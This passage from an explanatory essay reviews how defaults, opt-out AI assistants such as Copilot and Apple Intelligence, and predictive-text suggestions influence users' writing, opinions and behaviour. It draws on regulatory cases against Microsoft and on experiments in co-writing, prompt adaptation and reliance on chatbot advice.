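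Mackay's participants worked at a technical university, so people elsewhere may have found customisation harder. Jared Spool reported a more extreme result for Word in *Do Users Change Their Settings?* (2011). Years earlier, his team had asked people to send in the file where Word kept its settings. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% of them had changed anything. The survey was informal, but people who can find and email a settings file are probably more confident with computers than most, so the figure for all users may have been even lower.

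Spool's team also interviewed some of these users about automatic saving, which was off by default in Word at the time. The users assumed that Microsoft had a good reason for leaving it off. A lack of time therefore doesn't fully explain why they kept the default. They took it as advice from someone who knew better, much as the students in the cockpit simulator trusted the monitoring aid.

Research on defaults outside software supports both explanations. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. People were more likely to end up with an option when it was the default. The effect was fairly large on average, at 0.68 standard deviations, but varied a great deal between studies. The researchers considered three reasons why defaults work: keeping one takes less effort, people may read it as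 a recommendation, and they may feel they already own the default and would lose something by giving it up.

The fact that most people leave a feature on is only weak evidence that they like it. They may be too busy to turn it off, or they may assume that the company knows best.

### AI assistants that come switched on

Technology companies have added AI assistants to familiar programs much as they added automatic formatting. The assistant arrives in an update, and anyone who doesn't want it has to opt out.

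At first, Apple asked people whether they wanted Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for writing, summarising and other tasks. With iOS 18.3, in January 2025, it began turning the features on automatically when people set up or updated a compatible iPhone. People can turn Apple Intelligence off with a single switch in the settings.

Google also added its Gemini assistant to its paid Workspace plans for businesses in January 2025 and raised the plans' prices. Personal Gmail users control many AI features through a broader setting called "smart features". Google leaves it on by default in the United States but not in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Japan. Turning it off also removes older features, such as automatic sorting of mail into tabs, so a user who wants the tabs but not the AI has a reason to leave the setting on.

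Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can draft and edit text in Word. In January 2025, Microsoft added it to the Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, in most of the world. People can switch Copilot off in Word's options, but they have to do so separately in other programs, and switching it off doesn't lower the subscription price. Microsoft at first limited Copilot in Family plans to the subscriber. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft 365 Family/Premium*, the company has since given access to all members (up to six people) and added an option to manage children's access.

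Existing customers who didn't want to pay for Copilot had to switch to a "Classic" plan. In the UK, the Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot, and the Classic version costs £59.99, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft moved customers to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out.

In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission took Microsoft to the Federal Court, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers (*Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*). Microsoft had emailed them that Copilot was coming, that the annual price of the Personal plan would rise from A$109 to A$159, and that they could cancel if they didn't want to pay. The emails did not mention the Classic plan, which kept the old features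 at the old price. Subscribers could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

The Classic plan was harder to find than Word's formatting options. Someone looking for a setting at least has a menu to search, but a subscriber who wanted to keep Word had no obvious reason to start cancelling it.

About a week after the ACCC filed its case, Microsoft emailed Australian subscribers about the Classic plan and offered refunds to eligible customers who switched. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* quotes Microsoft's admission that "we could have been clearer". The number who accepted would be informative because these customers had finally been told about both plans, but it wouldn't measure how many wanted Copilot, since those who did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan.

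Microsoft is contesting the case. The law firm Maddocks describes Microsoft's defence in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026). The company accepts that neither the emails nor its October 2024 blog post mentioned the Classic plan. It argues that software subscribers should expect the product to change, and that the Classic plan was a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave. It says it had no duty to advertise such an offer to everyone. Microsoft also points to a blog post and a support article from January 2025 that mentioned the plan, and to lines in its emails about managing subscriptions.

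Maddocks expects these arguments to face difficulty because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message leaves on an ordinary reader. An email that lists a customer's choices but omits the cheapest can mislead even if the information is available elsewhere. The argument about changing software also seems irrelevant. It may justify adding Copilot, but the ACCC is complaining about what Microsoft told people when it did so. The court had not ruled as of early October 2026.

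Regulators in Europe are asking similar questions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 27 July 2026. The CMA says on its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), that it has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year. It has separately proposed closer oversight of Microsoft's business software. The News International reports in *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns* that the CMA will look at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot, with a decision due by February 2027.

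The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced its own investigation in June, partly because Microsoft appeared to have placed customers on the more expensive plan by default. Microsoft offered customers better information, and three free months if they moved to a cheaper plan. This would have left the default in place and relied on customers to change it. ANSA's *Antitrust rigetta impegni Microsoft su abbonamento a 'Microsoft 365'* reports that the authority rejected the offer in September, objecting that the information would reach customers long after Microsoft had imposed the new terms and that the free months might benefit only an extremely small number of people.

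## Do suggested words change what people write and believe?

Predictive text, such as a phone's suggestion bar, offers words a person hasn't typed yet, while spelling checkers and automatic formatting act on what she has already typed. Gmail's Smart Compose shows the rest of a phrase in grey, and she can press Tab to accept it. Smart replies offer a complete answer to a message, such as "Sounds good!", before she has written anything.

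These features use a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to come next, given the words so far. It bases the estimates on a large collection of text. After "Thanks for the", a keyboard might offer "update", "help" and "invite". If the writer types an r, the keyboard replaces them with words that start with r, such as "reminder". She sees what people most often write at that point in a sentence, which may not be what she was about to write.

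Accepting a suggestion takes one tap, while composing requires finding a word and typing it. Quinn and Zhai found that reading suggestions may take more time than the reduced typing saves. But suggestions probably save more effort when writers haven't decided what to say, which is also when suggestions are most likely to change what they write.

Suggested words could change only the text. A writer reviewing a restaurant might accept "great" where she would have typed "decent", and think no better of the restaurant. The suggestion could also change the opinion she gives when someone asks her afterwards, or what she believes weeks later, when the assistant is gone. Experiments have shown fairly clearly that suggestions change text, and there is reasonable evidence that they change the opinions people give minutes later. None of the experiments described here tested whether those changes last.

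### Captions and restaurant reviews

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs each on a touchscreen. For four of the captions, the keyboard always showed three suggested words. For another four it showed none, and for the rest it showed them only when the model assigned them a fairly high probability.

The researchers counted a word as predictable if the model would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions. People used an average of 6.7 unpredictable words per caption without suggestions and 5.6 when suggestions were always visible. The number of predictable words hardly changed, so captions were slightly shorter with suggestions, averaging 13.9 words instead of 14.6.

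Arnold and his colleagues thought that people sometimes replaced an unusual word with a common one, such as "hitter" with "man", and sometimes skipped a word altogether. For example, someone about to type "green" in "on a green tennis court" might see the keyboard suggest "tennis", tap it, and leave out the colour. A wish to save effort doesn't fully explain this, because people wrote their longest captions on the keyboard without suggestions, where they had to type every letter.

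The suggestions also reduced the number of typing errors people left and made most people faster, though fast typists gained less. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, people chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with none 20 times.

One word per caption is a small difference, and the researchers didn't claim that commercial keyboards would have the same effect. They had trained their model on captions, so it was unusually well suited to the task. Longer suggestions may have more influence. *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content* (Arnold, 2020) found that suggested phrases made writing even more predictable than suggested single words did.

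The caption experiment measured only text. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos had already come closer to measuring opinion in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018). They first trained a model on Yelp restaurant reviews, with equal numbers at each rating from one star to five. Its suggestions still leaned positive, because even a one-star review may contain a phrase like "a friend recommended this to me". At the beginnings of sentences, judges rated the suggested phrase as more positive than the reviewer's own words in 164 of 263 cases.

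In one experiment, 38 people each reviewed four restaurants, including some they had liked and some they hadn't. The keyboard's suggestions were skewed towards positive phrases for two of the reviews and towards negative phrases for the other two. Judges scored how much positive content each sentence contained, from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones. That gap was about three-quarters of the difference associated with an extra star in the person's own rating.

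There was no clear difference in negative content, but the "negative" keyboard's phrases were negative only by comparison and still slightly positive on average. The experiment also had no group without suggestions, so we can't tell from it how far an ordinary keyboard would move a review from what the person would have written alone.

The participants rated each restaurant before and after writing. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after the positive keyboard and 0.1 after the negative one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though 38 people are too few to rule out a small effect. But people who have eaten a bad meal know what it was like, and may be more willing to write a kinder sentence about the food than to change their opinion of it.

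Smart replies can also make writing more positive. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023) that people who used them while chatting wrote faster and used more positive emotional language. Their partners rated them as closer and more cooperative, but people gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using smart replies.

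A positive lean can also affect people who read the text. In an experiment described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries written by a language model. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. The researchers deliberately picked summaries that changed the framing a great deal, so most summaries would probably have less effect. The participants were also reading someone else's view rather than writing their own.

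### An assistant with an opinion

People reviewing a restaurant can draw on their own experience. They may have less to draw on when they write about a public question, so suggestions could have more influence on what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether suggestions influence views on such a question. In their study, 1,506 people in the United States wrote at least five sentences in reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society.

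About a third of the participants wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, whenever they paused. The researchers added hidden instructions so that one group saw suggestions in favour of social media and another saw suggestions against it. Separate judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence.

People without the assistant praised social media in 28% of their sentences and criticised it in 38%. Those who saw favourable suggestions were about twice as likely to praise it, and those who saw critical ones were about twice as likely to criticise it. On average, the assistant moved the opinion in a post by half a standard deviation.

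Some paid participants probably accepted whatever the assistant suggested so that they could finish, since posts written in under 160 seconds moved the most. But participants took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the assistant and wrote 63% with no help from it. Those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still moved by about a third of a standard deviation.

Jakesch and colleagues also surveyed people's opinions after the task. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had seen favourable suggestions. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations towards the favourable suggestions and 0.19 towards the critical ones. Both shifts were less than half the effect on the text, so researchers who looked only at the posts would have overestimated how far people had changed their minds.

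The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may stick to it. They assigned around 500 people to each group at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions anyway. A larger problem is that people gave their opinions in the same session as the writing task. Someone who has just written five sentences in praise of social media may say she approves of it only to be consistent, and may feel differently the next day.

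Few participants noticed that the suggestions were one-sided. Only 10% of those whose own view matched the suggestions thought they were unbalanced, and only 30% of those who disagreed with them did.

### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a stronger test, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, in Science Advances in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

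In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, and another saw an AI assistant's suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, which helped show whether the assistant changed people's minds only by exposing them to good arguments. People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The list of arguments had less effect.

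The half-point shift is an average, so it doesn't imply that most people changed sides. Half the participants could have moved one point while the rest didn't move at all.

About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. People who reject every suggestion are not a random sample, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone is a little risky. In the 2023 experiment, though, people who disagreed with the suggestions tended to accept fewer of them. If the same happened here, those who rejected everything would have started further from the position the AI suggested, which would make the shift harder to detect.

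For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the position suggested, while those who wrote without the assistant did not.

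The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions would be biased and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

This result makes it less likely that people deferred to the assistant because they thought it knew best, since a warning should then have made at least some difference. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable, and a general warning about bias doesn't help writers tell which of their thoughts came from the software. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might have to appear alongside the suggestion.

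She also listed several possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or work out what they think from it. Or the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. This last explanation seems to fit people who accepted no suggestions, since they had still read the arguments. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

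Four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 experiment, so this was a better test but not an independent replication. The researchers also biased the suggestions deliberately and consistently. An ordinary assistant's suggestions might lean different ways on different questions, or not noticeably lean at all, and would probably have less effect.

Participants in the second experiment took a baseline survey weeks before the writing task and a final survey soon after it. The results are therefore good evidence that people moved from an opinion they had held earlier, but not that the change lasted. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of an election. That number may be right, but the shift would have to last until election day and affect how people voted, and the experiments did not test either.

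An AI-written opinion can spread even if the writer's view stays the same, because she may choose to publish it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote an opinion paragraph, then edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about half of those, or a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They may be right, since many people find it hard to put their views into words, but we can't tell from this whether the AI version matched what they thought before they read it.

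### Whose words are the likely ones?

The words a model predicts depend on the text it learned from. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compared 60 people in India with 58 in the United States, none of whom had ever lived in another country. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without help.

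The model's most common suggestions about food included pizza and sushi, and those about festivals included Christmas, although the researchers hadn't told it to favour American culture. It adapted when they gave it text with an Indian context. A writer who had already typed "Diwali" would therefore probably see suitable suggestions, but one who paused after "My favourite festival is" might see "Christmas".

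With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans in both subject and style, and they sometimes described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. Essays within each country also became more alike.

Agarwal and colleagues also concluded that the Americans gained more from the suggestions, but this is less convincing. Suggestions cut the average time per essay by 35% for the Indians and 30% for the Americans, which was not a significant difference. The Americans gained more only when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of suggestions each person had accepted. The Indians accepted more, and each additional suggestion tends to save less time. The researchers tried to allow for this by leaving out essays with more than seven accepted suggestions.

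The researchers argued that the suggestions suited the Indians less well, citing in part the fact that the Indians altered them in 63.5% of their essays, compared with 59.4% for the Americans. With only 144 Indian essays and 116 American ones, a gap of four percentage points could easily be chance. The difference appears highly significant in the paper because the researchers resampled the same essays 100 times and tested the results as if each resample were a separate observation.

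The main finding about style doesn't depend on either of these comparisons, but it is only about text. If someone writes that her favourite food is pizza because the software offered "pizza", we can't tell from the essay what she would order for dinner.

### Do people now talk like chatbots?

If suggestions change people's own language, the change should persist when they write or speak without help. Researchers have looked for this lasting change in words that chatbots use unusually often. The best known of these words is "delve".

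These words have become much more common in academic writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. From the sudden rise of certain words, it estimated that researchers had used a language model for at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. But we can learn little about how researchers would write alone from abstracts that a chatbot drafted or edited.

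Speech is a better test, because people can't accept a suggested word in the middle of a conversation. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, first posted in 2024 and later extended, Yakura and colleagues analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found an abrupt increase in words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The podcasts are more informative than the talks, because an academic may read a talk from a script that a chatbot helped to write.

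*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examines unscripted conversation. In 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts, it found a moderate increase after 2022 in words associated with language models, but no consistent change in their synonyms. This makes it less likely that a change in the podcasts' topics explains the increase, since the synonyms would then probably have become more common too.

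Establishing the cause is harder. ChatGPT became available to much of the world at once, so researchers have no obvious comparison group that went without it. If a word was already becoming fashionable, some of the increase would have happened anyway. Researchers also tend to pick words that have already surged in writing, which may be the ones most likely to spread for other reasons. People who present science podcasts probably use chatbots more than most, so the increase may not have occurred in ordinary conversation. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change they found.

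Even if chatbots have changed how people speak, the influence may be indirect. A podcaster who has never used a chatbot could pick up "delve" from a colleague who read it in a chatbot-edited abstract. To measure the direct effect, researchers could randomly assign people to write with or without an assistant for several months, and record how both groups spoke before and after. But the group without an assistant would still come across AI-written text in their email and in the news, so the experiment would probably underestimate the total effect.

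## Do people change their own behaviour to suit an assistant?

People accommodate an assistant when they change their behaviour to make it work. A podcaster who picks up "delve" from a chatbot isn't doing this, because she isn't using the word to help the chatbot work. In the mid-1990s, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier argued that assistants would lead people to accommodate them without noticing, and that this would turn people into "lesser beings". He was attacking what the industry called intelligent agents, programs meant to learn a user's interests and act on her behalf, for example by choosing her morning news.

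### Lanier's argument

Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation*, describes how he thinks this happens:

1. A person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous.
2. She starts to think of the program as being like a person.
3. She comes to think of herself as being like the program.
4. She limits herself to the categories and procedures that the program can represent, without realising what she has lost.
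5. If the program also keeps a model of her, she limits her behaviour to what fits the model.

His example of lost categories is music made with MIDI, a format that stores music as separate notes. Someone who composes only in MIDI might gradually stop imagining sounds that fall between the notes. For the last step, he imagines a program that detects a person's interest in Balinese ritual, files it under travel and offers her a travel game show. If she watches it, that adds to the evidence that she likes travel.

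Lanier's argument depends heavily on the claim that people who see a computer as a person will come to see themselves as computers. He calls this "unavoidable psychological algebra", but a child who talks to a teddy bear doesn't come to see herself as a toy. He answers that a computer, unlike a bear, is made of ideas, so it contains a description of what music or a person is. This explains how people's view of themselves could change, but it isn't evidence that it does.

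He told readers to watch people using the Newton, Apple's early handheld computer, and see how they contorted themselves to take simple notes and how they favoured tasks that fitted into a database, such as "Call Mom!".

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) wrote that Americans borrow money they don't need because they know that credit-rating programs respond well to a record of borrowing. In his view, they make themselves stupid so that the software will seem smart.

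People can arrange their lives around a program's categories without deferring to it. A man may take out an unnecessary loan to improve his credit score because he wants a mortgage and knows the lender will look at the score. He may think the rating program is idiotic, and he doesn't have to think of it as a person. His reason differs from the one in Lanier's argument, so the problem is broader than Lanier's attack on agents suggests. It is also harder to cure by changing how people think about software, since the borrower would still need the mortgage.

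### The case for delegating to software

Pattie Maes, who built software agents at the MIT Media Lab, thought people had too much to do and so needed agents. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland wanted software to show people their options and leave them in control. They debated the question at two conferences in 1997, and excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

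Shneiderman showed a program that plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity, with sliders to filter them. He argued that people who can see all the possibilities and predict what the software will do are willing to take responsibility for their decisions. Maes replied that this suited an older kind of computer, which held only the files its owner had put there. She said the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, and that overloaded people would have to delegate to software as professors delegate to students.

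Maes also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Someone else was using it to photograph the debate, and almost all the pictures were unusable because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, usually the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman concluded that people need some knowledge to use an agent well. He put some of the blame on the photographer, some on himself for not explaining the camera, and some on the manufacturer for giving poor feedback.

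In an interview from the same period, Maes answered the charge that agents make people less human. She accepted that people lose abilities when they delegate, such as mental arithmetic once they had pocket calculators. She was happy to forget how to keep track of the milk in her fridge, but didn't want an agent to choose all her news, because it would offer more of what she already read until she had "tunnel vision".

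Maes therefore shared one of Lanier's main worries, but thought that designers could deal with it. Her group built a personalised newspaper in two versions. One selected articles for the reader, while the other kept the whole newspaper and highlighted the articles the reader would probably want. Readers may still skip the articles that aren't highlighted. Similarly, the strong writers in Galletta's experiment could see the whole letter, but they overlooked errors that Word hadn't underlined.

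Lanier's objection to agents was partly about who understands them. He said he would be satisfied if users could see and edit an agent's profile of them, but that the program would then no longer be an agent, because the user would have taken responsibility for what it did. This is close to Shneiderman's position. The dispute is also partly about definitions, since Maes used "agent" for any long-running program that acts for someone, whether or not that person can edit it.

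The claim that people adapt is easier to test. In *My Problem with Agents*, Lanier feared that people would adapt "gradually, and perhaps not even consciously", so researchers have to compare what people do in different conditions rather than just ask them.

### Talking to machines

People sometimes change how they speak when software misunderstands them. In *Predicting Hyperarticulate Speech During Human-Computer Error Resolution* (Oviatt, MacEachern and Levow, 1998), people talked to a simulated speech recogniser that sometimes failed to understand them. When they repeated themselves, they spoke more slowly, paused more and pronounced their words more carefully, much as they might for someone who is hard of hearing. Speaking this way to help the machine could make recognition worse, because developers had trained recognisers of that period mainly on ordinary speech.

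People also change the words they use. If one player in a picture-naming game calls an umbrella a "brolly", the other may start saying "brolly" too. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011), in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, found that people were more likely to copy a partner's words if they believed the partner was a computer. They copied more when the computer seemed basic than when it seemed advanced.

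This counts against Lanier's view that people adapted because they believed the software was smart. These players made the most allowances for the computer they thought least capable, probably because they didn't expect it to know more than one word for the same thing.

Some people have to adapt more than others. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2020 that speech recognisers from five companies made nearly twice as many errors with Black American speakers as with white ones. Mengesha and colleagues (2021) then asked African American users to keep diaries about voice technology. Participants described changing how they spoke to get better results, and said the errors made them feel the technology wasn't designed for them. The diaries don't measure how much participants' accents changed, or whether they spoke differently to other people afterwards. But these users knew they were changing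 their speech, and they did it to make up for the software's failures rather than out of deference to its intelligence.

### Writing prompts for a better model

Lanier doubted that an experiment could distinguish a computer getting smarter from a person getting stupider. He was thinking of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't tell, the machine may have improved, or the judge may have lowered her standards.

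Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) separated the machine's contribution from the person's in a different task. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, they asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture with an AI image generator. Participants typed a description (a prompt), looked at the result and tried again, at least ten times in 25 minutes. They earned an extra $8 if their best picture was among the top 20%. The researchers randomly gave some participants DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without saying which, and used software to score how closely each picture matched the target.

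People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer on average, and the difference grew as they went on. To measure how much the prompts contributed, the researchers ran both groups' prompts through both models. The table gives the average gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
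|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 (not significant) | 0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The rest came from people writing different prompts for it.

This split depends on which change comes first. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020 on the old model, and the new model accounts for the remaining 0.0144, or 88%. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first, which is the order that matters to a company that upgrades its software while its staff keep writing prompts in the old way. Even in that order, "about half" is a rough figure, because the p-value of 0.024 for the prompts' contribution implies a plausible range of very roughly 0.001 to 0.015.

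The experiment shows that people with different models wrote different prompts. Nobody in it switched models, so it doesn't measure how well someone used to one model would adjust to another. Participants did seem to learn by trial and error, with no clear sign that the more skilled ones gained more from it.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4, another OpenAI model, rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 made the picture. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. The rewriting might have helped people who wanted an attractive picture and didn't mind what was in it. For people with an exact picture in mind, it had much the same fault as the automatic formatting in Word that Postrel complained about.

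Participants with the better model gave it longer and more detailed instructions, and they got closer to what they were trying to make. These results don't fit the idea that people make themselves stupid so that software looks smart. But adapting took effort, and Jahani and colleagues note that prompts that suit one version of a model may work badly with the next. Both DALL-E models are now old, so people who learned their quirks in 2023 have probably had to learn new ones since.

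### Behaving differently to teach an AI

People who write prompts want a result straight away. They may also change their behaviour because they know an AI will learn from it.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it leaves both with nothing. In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

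These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did, but the groups did not differ significantly on offers of $4 to $6. Rejecting offers cost them money, but not much, because the bonus was 5% of the proceeds from one randomly chosen round. Refusing $3 cost 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen.

In a second experiment, people training the AI behaved the same way even when only other participants would meet it. This suggests that people in the first experiment weren't simply trying to get better offers for themselves in the later session, which paid a larger bonus. It is harder to rule out that they were affected by feeling watched. In the first experiment, people training the AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the others didn't. That reminder could have made them stricter about fairness, even if they gave little thought to what the AI would learn.

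*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. The researchers invited people back to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before were still less willing to accept unfair offers. The researchers call this a habit, though people may also have wanted to be consistent with how they first played.

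In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024), Kool suggested that people who rejected offers might have been following a natural dislike of unfairness without considering the future. The researchers hadn't asked them for their reasons.

A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), changed the incentives by having the AI learn to respond to proposals that participants would make in a later session. Someone who wanted as much money as possible should have accepted low offers, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept them. People still rejected unfair offers, which is evidence against self-interest as their motive. The researchers conclude that people relied on intuition, but someone who had thought carefully and decided that the AI ought to be fair would have made the same choices.

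In all of these experiments, people were trying to shape the software rather than fit in with it. People don't always do this for the sake of fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. The 2024 results still give some support to Lanier's concern about what happens to the person, because people kept behaving differently after their reason for doing so had gone.

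### Learning a tool or settling for less

A photographer with Shneiderman's camera can learn to focus on her subject in the centre, hold that setting and then move the frame. This is a skill, and it lets her take the picture she wanted. If she finds it tiresome, she may put every subject in the centre instead, and so take pictures that suit the camera. She may know that she is compromising and return to her old compositions when she buys a better camera. The outcome Lanier feared is that she stops thinking of other compositions, so that a better camera would make no difference.

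Most of the accommodation described so far is either a skill or a knowing compromise. People who repeat a word slowly still want the machine to recognise the same word. Geneticists who renamed SEPT2 went on studying the same gene. Jahani and colleagues couldn't have detected a change of aim, because they chose the picture that each person had to reproduce. Researchers could test this better by asking people to describe the picture they want before they see what the software can do, then comparing that description with the picture they settle for. Offering them a more capable program afterwards would help show whether they still want the picture they first described.

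There is good evidence for the first step in the chain Lanier describes. In Klingbeil's trust game, people gave advice more weight because they were told it came from an AI. Separately, pilots shut down engines in response to a message that they later said wasn't enough to justify doing so.

The evidence that people treat a program as a person is weaker. In the 2023 experiment, Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference in how people responded to offers from an AI and from a human. But both appeared as anonymous silhouettes, which may have made the distinction easy to ignore. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compared how people treated AI and human partners in five economic games, including games of trust and cooperation. People evidently did not treat the AI just like another person, because in every game they made more choices that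 lowered payoffs when they faced an AI.

None of these experiments measured whether people came to see themselves as similar to the software, so that part of the argument still rests on Lanier's observation of computer users. There is some evidence that people keep to what a program can offer, at least while they are using it. Arnold's volunteers wrote plainer captions when a keyboard suggested words, and Agarwal's Indian participants wrote more like Americans.

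The kind of loss Lanier describes would be hardest to find in people who have always used the software. A composer who worked with tape or a violin before learning MIDI can say what she has given up, but someone who learned to compose in MIDI has no earlier music to compare. Researchers would need to look instead at what similar beginners write with other instruments.

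## How often do people follow an AI assistant when it is wrong?

People who have adapted to an AI assistant may still notice its mistakes. In recent experiments, people followed wrong advice anywhere from about 4% to 80% of the time. The people and tasks differed, but much of the range comes from how the researchers counted. When measured the same way, the results for four of the groups fall between 4% and 9%.

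### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) report the 80% figure in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants answered seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

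In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside the puzzle. Those with the chatbot could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in the final answer themselves. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly directed the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

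The table gives the percentage of puzzles that people answered correctly, including those on which they ignored the chatbot. It leaves out the second experiment, which was about time pressure.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

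In the first experiment, the chatbot lowered accuracy by only about 14 percentage points when it was wrong, even though people who consulted it then followed it 79.8% of the time. People didn't consult it on 47% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they followed it on only about 42% of those puzzles. Many would also have given the same wrong answer without it, because the researchers had made the chatbot give the wrong answer that people find tempting. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

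A rough calculation separates the mistakes the chatbot caused from those people would have made anyway. People consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles. If it affected only their answers to those puzzles, a loss of 14.3 points across all the puzzles amounts to about 27 points on the ones where they consulted it. So for every 100 wrong answers people got from the chatbot, they accepted about 80, but made only about 27 more mistakes than they would have made alone.

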